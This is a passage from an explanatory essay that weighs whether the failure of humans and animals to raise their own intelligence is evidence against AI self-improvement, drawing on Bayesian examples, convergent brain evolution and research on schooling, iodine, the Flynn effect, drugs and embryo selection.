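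These numbers only illustrate the point, and 1 in 4 is not a forecast for AI. Nobody has measured the correlation, and it cannot be the same for every pair, since a human has far more in common with a chimpanzee than with a bee. Laplace's rule assumes that before the first attempt all values of the chance of success are equally likely. It starts at 1 in 2 with no evidence, and most of the 1 in 4 comes from that starting point. The rule also assumes that the next attempt is like the earlier ones, which is what the two sides dispute.

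Putting an effective sample size into Laplace's rule is itself a shortcut, because two situations with the same correlation can have different answers. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether all 1,000 species share a single outcome or each has its own. The correlation between any two species is again 0.5. But if all 1,000 fail, they almost certainly shared one outcome, since 1,000 separate failures would be very unlikely. The chance of success for a new, independent attempt is then about 1 in 3.

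The low effective sample size also doesn't make another ape more likely to succeed. If apes have failed because of the way they inherit their brains, the next ape will almost certainly fail too. Only an attempt from outside the lineage has better odds than we would estimate from the long record of failures.

### Two barriers that predict the same record

Laplace's rule ignores the reasons for failure, which are what the two sides disagree about. Comparing the explanations directly is more informative. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone gives a probability of 30 per cent to a general barrier that would stop any intelligence, 50 per cent to a lineage-specific barrier that comes from how evolved brains are built and inherited, and 20 per cent to no barrier. Suppose they also think that, if there is no barrier, the chance that everyone would have failed so far is one half.

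Either barrier would guarantee that every human and animal failed. The overall probability of the record is therefore

0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90

By Bayes' theorem, universal failure raises the probability of a general barrier by only 3 percentage points, to 0.30/0.90, or 33 per cent. The probability of a lineage-specific barrier rises to 56 per cent, and that of no barrier falls to 11 per cent.

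The record of failure is good evidence that something stops evolved minds, but more failures would do little to raise the probability that the barrier is general. Even if universal failure were impossible without a barrier, that probability would rise only to 0.30/0.80, or 37.5 per cent. The record doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of barrier, because both predict it equally well, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 5.

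A failure by a mind outside the lineage would be much more informative. Suppose such a mind makes a serious attempt, and that it would certainly fail if there were a general barrier but would otherwise have an even chance of success. If it fails, the probability of a general barrier rises from 33 per cent to 50 per cent. That one failure would raise the probability more than all the related failures together, so animals whose intelligence evolved separately from ours are worth more attention than more apes.

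The result depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who starts by giving the general barrier 90 per cent and each alternative 5 per cent ends up at 92 per cent for the barrier. The common-ancestry reply gives this person no reason to change their mind, but it means they need to defend the 90 per cent with an argument about how minds work, since they cannot get that figure by counting failures.

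### What the reply leaves open

If the human record is only weak evidence about AI, it also gives us no reason to expect that AI systems will improve themselves. In the example, the person who first gave a general barrier a 30 per cent chance still gives it about a third, which is too high to be confident that there is no barrier. People who use the reply to argue that recursive self-improvement is likely need some further reason, such as what AI systems have done so far.

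The reply also has to assume that AI lacks whatever caused the shared failure, which common ancestry alone cannot establish. For example, no animal has run faster than light. Someone could object that these failures are not independent because all animals share ancestors, but the common cause is physics, and a machine would fail too. We don't know whether the cause of failed self-improvement also applies to machines, like the speed of light, or is specific to animals, like their lack of wheels. The reply shows that a cause specific to our lineage would explain the shared failure, but its supporters still have to identify that cause and show that machines don't have it.

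Defenders of the argument from human failure have the same task in reverse. Any cause they name has to pass the chimpanzee test, which means it must be consistent with humans being as capable as they are.

### Whether a model trained on human text is outside the lineage

AI systems do not descend from apes, but people build them and train language models largely on human writing. So it is not obvious that a language model counts as an independent case.

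*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes how AI researchers took some of their basic ideas from the study of brains. Artificial neural networks store information in the strength of the connections between units, as brains do. Convolutional networks, which are good at recognising images, borrow from the visual cortex. But the essay argues that AI has since moved away from the brain. Its main example is the transformer, a design from 2017 that underlies today's language models. A transformer works in separate steps instead of continuous time, and it lacks the looped connections that the brain uses to keep track of recent events. Its central operation multiplies two sets of activity together, which real neurons could do only awkwardly.

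Language models are built very differently from any animal brain. If humans fail because of the physical structure of their brains, training on human writing does not by itself give a transformer the same problem, because text cannot pass on a physical limit such as skull size.

Ideas and habits of thought do pass through text. If people have failed because everybody misunderstands intelligence in the same way, a model that learns from their writing may well pick up the same misunderstanding. It could also learn which questions people consider worth asking and overlook those nobody asked. Such a barrier would have a specifically human origin but would still affect the model.

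The earlier example shows how much this matters. After the update, the general barrier had a probability of 33 per cent and the lineage-specific barrier 56 per cent. If nothing harmful passes through text, the chance that an AI faces a barrier is 33 per cent. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the lineage-specific barrier carries over, the total becomes 33 + 0.4 × 56, or about 56 per cent. The 40 per cent is invented, but including it raises the result by more than 20 points, compared with 3 points for the failure of every human and animal that ever lived.

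A system that learns from people can surpass them. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the original AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games, and it still beat the best human players. Yudkowsky sees no sharp division between Go and more general skills, and points out that humanity learned by "a certain sort of self-play", since no aliens taught us. The comparison is suggestive, but humanity could test its ideas against the physical world, and a Go program has rules that determine who won. A language model can similarly surpass its human sources only where something other than human opinion, such as an experiment or a program that checks proofs, can show when it is wrong.

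The inheritance can also be an advantage. Human writing includes machine learning textbooks, published research and a great deal of working code, so a language model can learn much of what people know about building language models. Earlier minds, such as those of apes, would have needed similar knowledge about their own brains to improve themselves, but they were not born with it. A language model therefore shares more with humans, including useful knowledge, than the simplest version of the common-ancestry reply assumes.

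AI systems are also related to one another, because companies train them on much of the same text and use similar designs. If twenty of them tried and failed to design a better successor, the failures would not be independent, and Felsenstein's warning would apply to them as well.

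## What separately evolved animal minds can tell us

The common-ancestry reply is weaker if complex brains evolved more than once. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 320 million years ago, and those of octopuses much earlier. If these animals became intelligent separately, and none of them designed a more intelligent successor, a supporter of the argument from human failure could count them as independent failures. Whether they should be counted this way depends on which parts of their brains evolved separately and whether not designing a successor counts as a failure.

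### Homology and convergence

Biologists distinguish two kinds of resemblance between species. Homology is a likeness inherited from a common ancestor. A human arm and a bat's wing have matching bones because humans and bats descend from the same four-limbed animal. In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked. Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor had no wings.

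The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs and convergent as wings, so we have to ask about separate evolution for each feature rather than for the whole organ. Marco Grillo, who worked on one of the bird-brain studies described below, uses the same comparison in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). He says the brain circuits of birds and mammals look alike in function, but their embryos build them in radically different ways.

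### Similar circuits in birds and mammals

Mammals have a neocortex, an outer sheet of brain tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds have nothing that looks like it, so early neuroanatomists concluded that birds act mostly by reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how later research overturned that view. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, saw that the neocortex and the ridge grow from different places, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

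The circuit has three main groups of neurons. The first receives signals from the senses through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and passes them to the second, which combines information. The third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared these circuits cell by cell. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied chicks, mice and geckos. They injected the animals at different stages of development with a chemical that dividing cells take up, which marks the neurons that form at about that time. This let them work out when each station of the circuit forms.

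The neurons form in a different order in the two animals. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the receiving neurons form first, while in the mouse other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex join the circuit and combine information, but the last ones in the corresponding part of the chick's brain take no part in it. The neocortex also grows from the upper part of the pallium, a region in every vertebrate embryo's brain. The chick's ridge grows from the lower part, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas that deal with smell. Geckos have two such circuits, one that forms in the mammalian order and one that forms in the same order as the chick's ridge.

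Members of the same team had earlier found that the circuits of the cerebellum form in nearly the same sequence across reptiles, birds and mammals. So brain circuits don't all vary as much between species as the sensory circuits do, which makes separate origins a much better explanation for the sensory circuits.

The researchers also compared which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were very similar in chick and mouse, but excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, mostly were not. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues found the same broad pattern, except in the hippocampus, where excitatory neurons have changed little. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that you can build the same circuits from different cell types.

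In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and their colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. They report that these sequences are highly similar in birds and mammals for inhibitory neurons but vary for excitatory neurons. Among excitatory neurons, the closest match is between those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex and those in a bird region called the mesopallium.

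So birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits separately, from partly inherited components, though Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out an ancestral circuit that kept its function while its development changed. They consider this unlikely, partly because nobody has confirmed a similar circuit in fish or amphibians. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, had proposed that the common ancestor already had several of the neuron types found in the layers of the neocortex. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections and functions of the neocortex back even further, to the first vertebrates.

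The circuits also differ. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, the receiving neurons in a bird's dorsal ventricular ridge send signals directly to the striatum, a region that helps prepare movements. Mammals use this kind of route less.

The most important result for the argument from human failure may be that an animal doesn't need a mammal's brain to be clever. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün compares a bird with a 10-gram brain to a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one and finds that they do much the same things. Any barrier that depends on the layout of the neocortex is therefore specific to mammals. But crows haven't improved their own design either, so a supporter of the argument can say that the obstacle must be something more basic than the neocortex.

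### Octopuses, and how far convergence goes

Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, are more distantly related to humans. Biologists usually date their last common ancestor with vertebrates to between 500 and 600 million years ago. It was probably a small, simple animal with nothing like the brain of an octopus or a crow. Octopuses can learn to solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from aquarium tanks.

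Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring in complex ways. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), use the octopus to question the idea that intelligence is one thing that many species have evolved. They accept that different animals have converged on similar behaviour, but argue that the processes behind it differ because each brain evolved to guide a particular body through a particular world.

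Robert Barton, an anthropologist, and Louise Barrett, a psychologist, object to the common practice of treating an animal's senses and limbs as distractions from its "real" cognition. In one experiment they cite, researchers performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three primate species. How well each species predicted the outcome depended on how far its own thumbs could oppose its fingers. Similarly, a baby who fails a standard test of whether infants keep track of a hidden object can pass if an experimenter puts weights on its arms or stands it up. Neither change should matter if the test measured only a concept stored in the brain.

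If Barton and Barrett are right, crows, octopuses and people are specialists at different things. It would then be misleading to rank them on one scale and note that none has designed anything that ranks higher. They would also be less useful as repeated trials of "intelligence".

Their case is strong for animals but weaker for machines. They mention Deep Blue, which succeeded at chess without an animal's body or senses. Writing code and designing neural networks are more like chess than like catching crabs, so an AI system could conceivably become good at them without exploring the world as an animal does.

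In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein take a more computational view, proposing five major changes in how nervous systems process information. The first produced decentralised nets of neurons, like those of jellyfish, and the second produced central nervous systems that coordinate the body. The third produced recurrent systems, in which signals loop back and influence later processing. The fourth produced laminated systems, which run many such loops side by side, and the fifth produced reflective systems, which can change how information flows through them to suit the task.

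Their main idea is that each change alters what can evolve afterwards. A lineage that still has a simple nerve net may produce thousands of species without coming near the abilities that looped circuits make possible. If designing a mind requires a reflective system, those species are no evidence of what a reflective system can design. Barton and Barrett find the framework interesting but think its emphasis on central computation gives the senses too small a part. The account also doesn't show that reflection is enough for self-improvement, since an animal's brain can reroute information without the animal knowing how to build a better brain.

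### What every animal brain still has in common

Circuits that evolved separately can still share constraints. Octopus and crow brains are both made of neurons, which send signals more slowly than electronic circuits do. Both get their energy from food that the animal has to find. Both grow from a single fertilised egg, so their parts have to form through cell division in the embryo rather than being installed ready-made. Natural selection shaped both by favouring animals that left more offspring, whether or not they were good at designing minds.

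Any of these could be a lineage-specific barrier, where the lineage includes every animal. Crows and octopuses would then fail for the same reason as humans, however long ago their ancestors separated. To rule out such a barrier, we would need a mind that did not grow from an egg or evolve by natural selection, and no animal has one.

The reason bird and mammal circuits converged may even make the failures less independent. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues mathematically modelled chick and mouse circuits as they grow, adding simulated neurons at the rates they had measured. Both networks developed similar spontaneous activity despite their different timetables. When the researchers swapped the timetables of different regions within a circuit, the resulting networks scored lower on a measure of how their connections were organised. The researchers suggest that birds and mammals arrived at similar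 circuits because both had to meet the same requirements for efficiency.

The model greatly simplifies brains, and the team presents this explanation as speculation. But if the explanation is right, the constraints that pushed birds and mammals towards the same circuit could also have stopped them at the same point. Some of these constraints might also apply to machines. For example, every physical computer has to spend energy moving information from one place to another. Other constraints, such as the need to fit a growing brain inside an egg, clearly don't apply.

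Octopuses could help here because they differ from vertebrates in many other ways. The neuroscientist Bradley Colquitt suggested to Quanta Magazine that studying how octopuses evolved intelligence might reveal constraints that apply to all animals. Those constraints would not necessarily apply to all possible minds.

### Whether animals have failed at all

No animal other than humans is known to have tried to design a mind. A failure requires an attempt, so we have no grounds for counting the crow and the octopus as failures, as we have done so far.

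To attempt to build something more capable, a designer must at least want to do so, be able to change something that affects capability, and have some way to tell whether the change worked. A New Caledonian crow that picks a tool to reach food meets all three conditions for that task, and it can fail by picking the wrong tool. Crows make no comparable attempt to improve crow brains. When they breed, they pass on genes that they did not choose and cannot alter.

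The chance that an animal designs a greater mind is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If the first chance is zero, the product is zero, even for a species that would have excellent odds of success if it tried. In Laplace's rule, a species that never tries adds nothing to n, the number of failures.

A defender of the argument from human failure can reasonably reply that crows didn't try because they couldn't, and that being unable even to form the plan is a more basic failure than trying and falling short. This shows that the intelligence of a crow or an octopus is not enough to design a successor. But the question about AI concerns systems that can follow a request to design a better model, write the code and read the test results. These systems can get past the planning stage, where the crow failed, although something else may stop them later.

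The same answer has some force for people who expect self-improvement to start on its own once a mind is moderately intelligent. Animal evolution has produced many moderately intelligent minds, and apparently none of them started improving themselves. However, an AI system does not need to think of improving itself, because its developers can assign it that task.

### Hall's argument from animals

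The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall put the animal record into an explicit argument well before today's language models existed. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learning program could improve itself without limit. He calls this hypothetical ability "universality" and states the case against it, which he names the argument from animals, roughly as follows:

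1. Crows, parrots, dolphins, whales and chimpanzees all learn, but each species can form only certain kinds of concept.
2. Chimpanzees will therefore never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it.
3. Humans also learn in set phases, mostly in childhood, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. They don't experience runaway self-improvement.
4. So no known intelligence has universality, and people who believe in it must show how it could work.

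The fourth step only shifts the burden of proof. It does not show that universality is impossible, and Hall himself ends up rejecting the argument. His main reply is that these examples come from minds below a threshold. Similarly, someone who heats water at sea level only to 20, 50 and 90 degrees Celsius will never see it boil, and even a million repetitions would be a bad guide to what happens at 100 degrees.

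Hall's evidence for a threshold is the gap between humans and their relatives. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only about five million years ago. Yet Hall wrote in 2007 that there were only about 100,000 chimpanzees, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. He argues that only a difference in kind can explain such a large difference in results, and he proposes that humans have a general learning ability that chimpanzees lack. He adds that Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours but hardly changed their technology for 100,000 years, though he warns that his source on their rate of innovation was already out of date.

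The gap between humans and chimpanzees is real, but we can't tell from the gap alone what caused it. If Hanson is right that humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture, a single human mind might not be different in kind from a chimpanzee's.

Hall partly accepts this possibility. He finds his argument from the scientific community the most convincing, because science as a whole seems able to keep learning even though individuals forget, grow old and become set in their ways. He argues that if engineers can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them. He suggests that the average person may be just below the threshold and that AI systems would need the ability of research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than many people imagined.

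This last suggestion deserves little weight because it depends on IQ figures that Hall admits don't measure inventiveness. It is also hard to see how anyone could tell learning that has no limit from learning whose limit science hasn't reached. But his threshold is higher than the present dispute requires, since a mind could design a successor more capable than itself without being capable of unlimited self-improvement. Hall points out that a mind able to create its equal would not necessarily be able to improve itself forever. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a related threshold of complexity for machines that build other machines.

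Proposing a threshold after the fact is an easy way to defend almost any prediction against past failures. The animal record would look the same whether the threshold were just above human ability, far beyond anything we could build, or nonexistent. Hall's reply therefore blocks the inference from chimpanzees to AI but gives no reason to expect AI to succeed.

### How much the animal record adds

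Barton and Barrett count three lineages that independently evolved complex, centralised brains: chordates (which include all vertebrates), cephalopods, and arthropods (which include insects). If we count birds and mammals separately, there are four cases, and three of them (birds, cephalopods and arthropods) exclude humans. We can use invented numbers to illustrate what these three could contribute.

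Suppose that someone who hasn't yet considered birds, cephalopods and arthropods gives a general barrier a probability of one in three. Suppose also that, without such a barrier, each lineage independently had an even chance of producing a designer of greater minds by now. The chance that all three would fail is 1/8. Their failure would raise the probability of a general barrier to

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/8) = 0.80

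This would be strong evidence for the argument from human failure, provided that the separately evolved lineages had a real chance and nothing else held them all back.

Some barrier, such as having to grow a brain from an egg, might instead affect every animal but not machines. If a general barrier, an animal-wide barrier and no barrier each start at one in three, the same three failures raise the probability of a general barrier to only 47 per cent. The probability of an animal-wide barrier also rises to 47 per cent, because the failures are equally likely under either barrier.

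The lack of attempts matters even more. If each lineage had only one chance in 1,000 of producing a designer even without a barrier, their failure to produce one raises the probability of a general barrier only from 33.3 to 33.4 per cent. One in 1,000 is a guess, but the true figure is surely far below an even chance for animals that have never shown any sign of trying. Convergence gives the argument from human failure more independent lineages than the common-ancestry reply suggests, but on these assumptions they add almost nothing to the case that AI will fail. Nearly all the useful evidence from biology has to come from humans, the only species known to have tried to raise its own intelligence.

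## What humans have achieved in raising their own intelligence

People have tried to raise human intelligence with schools, better diets, drugs, brain training, electric currents applied to the head and, most recently, genetic tests on embryos. Some of these methods have worked, so the claim that humans have failed needs to be more precise. It could mean that nobody has raised human intelligence at all, that nobody has raised it by much, or that no gain has helped people find the next one.

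Most of the evidence comes from IQ tests, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this tendency general intelligence, or *g*. Practice or teaching can raise scores on some tests without changing *g*. This matters because finding a way to improve the brain takes much more than skill at one type of puzzle.

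### Schooling

Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing graduates with early leavers can't show that school raised their intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people, from studies that had tried to get round this problem in three ways.

| Comparison | People | Gain per extra year | How long the gain lasted |
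|---|---|---|---|
| People with more and less education, adjusted for an earlier test | 51,645 | 1.2 points | Fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the length of compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 points | No significant decline up to age 71 |
| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 points | Unknown, as the children were about 10 |

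Changes in schooling laws give the best evidence of how education affects adult intelligence, because pupils don't choose when a law changes. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, men scored about 3.7 IQ points higher on military tests at 19 for each extra year of schooling.

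The evidence about university is weaker. A test at age 10 is an imperfect measure of ability at 18, so adjusting for it removes only part of future students' head start. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues corrected for this in British data (*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, 2024) and also allowed for the crudeness of the adult test. The estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education, with somewhat more of it in the first two years.

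Across all three designs, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found an average gain of 3.4 IQ points per year of education. Twelve years at that rate would add 41 points, but they knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains accumulate, and they thought each further year probably helps less. The gains appeared on tests of reasoning and memory as well as knowledge, but most of the studies used separate tests and couldn't show whether *g* had improved. When Ritchie and two colleagues examined this in Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70, education seemed to have improved specific skills rather than *g*.

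Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call education "the most consistent, robust, and durable method yet to be identified" for raising intelligence. They knew of no study of whether the IQ points people gain from school improve their work or health, so we can't say whether those points make anyone better at finding further enhancements. School does help in another way, by teaching the biology and statistics that brain research requires, but Chollet accepts that people can improve through culture like this.

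### Iodine and the removal of a deficit

The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a foetus needs for its brain to develop. For roughly the first 12 weeks of pregnancy, the foetus depends entirely on its mother's supply of these hormones. Severe iodine deficiency in that period can cause irreversible brain damage, and adding iodine to salt is a cheap way to prevent it.

The gains from iodine can be large. *Benefits of Docosahexaenoic Acid, Folic Acid, Vitamin D and Iodine* summarises a meta-analysis of 37 Chinese studies with 12,291 children. Children in areas with plentiful iodine scored about 12 IQ points higher than children in severely deficient areas who received no supplements. The gap was only 4.8 points when the children in deficient areas had received iodine before and after birth. The studies compared communities or periods, so other differences, such as poverty, may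 explain part of the gap.

More iodine doesn't keep raising intelligence. *Effect of Iodine Nutrition During Pregnancy and Lactation on Child Cognitive Outcomes* (Ma and Brough, 2025) reports that trials in places with mild to moderate deficiency have shown no consistent benefit, and that too much iodine may do harm. In an Australian study of 794 pregnant women, children had lower cognitive scores if their mothers had consumed less than about 185 or more than about 370 micrograms of iodine a day.

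Treating iodine deficiency after early childhood may still help a little. A 2026 review, *Diet and the Developing Brain*, found four studies of iodine-deficient adolescents. Three reported better nonverbal reasoning after treatment, though some had flawed comparison groups. There was little sign of improvement in memory or planning.

Iodine lets a brain develop normally. It has probably done more for human intelligence than any drug, and some of the children it protected presumably became scientists. But a population can make this gain only once, and extra iodine doesn't help a person who already gets enough.

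### A century of rising scores

Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The meta-analysis *One Century of Global IQ Gains* covers almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Overall scores rose by about 0.28 points a year, or nearly 30 points in all. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence, which ask people to solve unfamiliar problems, rose fastest, at 0.41 points a year. Scores on tests of accumulated knowledge rose by 0.21 points a year.

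This rise would be a huge improvement if it all reflected general intelligence, but much of it seems to have come from something narrower. Otherwise, the average person in 1909 would have had an intelligence equivalent to an IQ of about 70 today, which is very hard to believe because doctors consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability at around that level.

Norway's test records provide an unusually good check because its armed forces have given young men the same test since 1954. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mostly from the part of the test in which people complete patterns of shapes, and the later decline mostly from the questions on words and arithmetic. Nordmo and colleagues attribute neither trend to a change in general mental ability (*g*). *To g or Not to g?*, a 2026 study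 of 1,187 children, also found that the gains differed a good deal between subtests and did not closely follow how strongly each subtest reflects *g*.

In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) use the decathlon to explain how IQ scores could rise without a rise in general intelligence. An athlete who trains hard for the javelin can raise their total score without becoming a better all-round athlete. Modern life may similarly have trained people in abstract puzzles. The comparison is plausible, but the study's own data, from 204 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers, showed no sign that different abilities had become less closely linked.

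In several countries the scores have since fallen. In a study of Norwegian conscripts, the average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989, according to the magazine Reason. That study, *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), found that differences between older and younger brothers were enough to account for both the rise and the fall. Since full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, genetic change in the population can't explain either trend.

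Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, report a steeper fall in Germany. Among 19,474 students, scores on a test of reasoning with figures dropped by about 5 points in ten years. Most of the drop came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. The researchers checked that the questions still worked the same way relative to one another, but this check could have missed it if every question had become slightly harder on a screen.

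The gains in scores have been getting smaller since about the 1980s, whereas we would expect them to speed up if higher scores had made people better at raising scores. One common explanation is that better nutrition, medical care and schooling have already produced most of the gains they can in rich countries. The slowdown is only weak evidence against self-improvement, because nobody was using the higher scores to plan the next increase.

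### Drugs, training and electrical stimulation

Healthy students take stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall) in the hope of thinking better. The most consistent benefit is to memory. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a 2015 review, reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine help healthy people recall or recognise material some time after learning it. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials that also found some effect on memory, but no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, which includes planning and self-control.

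Other trials found no cognitive improvement. *Enhancement stimulants* reports that a double-blind trial of Adderall, large enough to detect medium-sized effects, found none across many measures of memory, executive function and creativity. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug improved people's sense of wellbeing but not their performance. But many participants scored close to the maximum on the attention tests, so those tests had little room to show improvement.

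In *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested stimulants on a task closer to research. They gave 40 healthy adults stimulants or a placebo and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve picking the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. On the drugs, people put in more effort but chose their moves less well. Looking for a new treatment also involves choosing among a vast number of combinations, so stimulants may not help scientists find better stimulants. The sample was small, and the drugs wear off within a day.

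*Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that such drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training. For a time, computer training looked more promising. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that a few weeks of practice on a difficult working-memory task (one that requires holding information in mind while using it) raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence. They also reported that people who practised more gained more. If practice at one task improved thinking in general, people could have used the improvement on almost anything, including the design of better training.

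Later evidence went against this. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Trained people improved on memory tasks like those they had practised. But the studies that gave the control group some other activity together showed no convincing gain in intelligence, reading or arithmetic.

Passing weak electric currents through the scalp has had similarly mixed results. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of direct-current stimulation in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) had more success with alternating currents tuned to brain rhythms. They stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days, which improved their memory for lists of words for at least a month. This is a real gain, but in a specific ability and in an age group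 whose memory has usually declined.

Implants can act more precisely, but surgeons place them in people who already need brain surgery. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) worked with 25 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A computer predicted from brain activity when a patient was about to fail to store a word, and stimulated the temporal lobe at that moment. This increased the number of words patients recalled by about 15 per cent. Other implants let paralysed people move a cursor by thought, but don't improve their reasoning.

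### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Choosing the embryo with the highest score for intelligence should, on average, give a slightly more intelligent child, though all estimates of the gain so far are predictions.

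The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

15 × √(R²/2) × k

where R² is the share of the differences between people that the score can predict. It is halved because siblings differ from one another genetically only about half as much as unrelated people do, measured by variance. The last term, k, is how far the best of n random draws is expected to lie above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for 5 embryos and 1.54 for 10.

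| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score predicts 5% of differences | Gain if it predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 18.8 points |

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that selecting embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points with the polygenic scores and numbers of embryos available at the time. The right-hand column matches the assumptions of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), who asked what a nearly perfect score could achieve. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only a few points in either column, so better prediction would help much more than extra embryos.

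The calculation assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as accurately as it does between strangers. Scores for education and cognitive ability usually predict less accurately within families, partly because parents' genes also affect the home in which a child grows up. It also assumes that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, and many don't. Even if the calculated average is correct, the result for any one family is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues found that in large families with adult children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

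Companies already sell such predictions. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to rank couples' embryos by predicted IQ and claimed gains of more than six points. In 2025 another, Nucleus Genomics, began selling embryo reports that included predicted intelligence. Children born after these services began would still be very young in 2026, so nobody can yet check the predictions against their adult intelligence.

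Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection without waiting for children to grow up. Laboratories would turn cells from a chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and choose again. They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Nobody has done this with human embryos, and genetic scores that predict intelligence among people alive today might not work for such unusual combinations of genes. The process would also not be recursive, because people born from the selected embryos could improve the method only after growing up and becoming geneticists.

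### Smarter mice and larger monkey brains

Experiments on animals can go much further than experiments on people. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues altered mice to produce extra NR2B in the forebrain. NR2B is part of a receptor that helps strengthen the connection between two nerve cells when both are active. NR2B keeps the receptor open for longer, and young animals have more of it than adults do.

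A single genetic change improved the altered mice's learning on several different tests. They remembered a familiar object for up to three days, though after a week they remembered it no better than ordinary mice. They also found a hidden platform in a pool of water sooner, and learned more quickly both to fear a signal and to stop fearing it. The change had a drawback, however, as Feng Wei and colleagues found in 2001 that mice altered in this way reacted more strongly to lasting pain. In everything else that anyone tested, the altered mice were like ordinary mice.

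Later experiments used human genes. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans, causes the cells that build the neocortex to multiply. Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) put it into marmosets, and the foetuses developed a larger, more folded neocortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so they could not study how the animals would have behaved. Lei Xing and colleagues (2021) reported that adult mice with the same gene had a larger neocortex and more flexible memory.

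Lei Shi and colleagues (2019) gave rhesus monkeys the human version of *MCPH1*, a gene involved in brain growth. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly, as human brains do, but were no larger than those of other monkeys. The few monkeys that survived to be tested did better on short-term memory.

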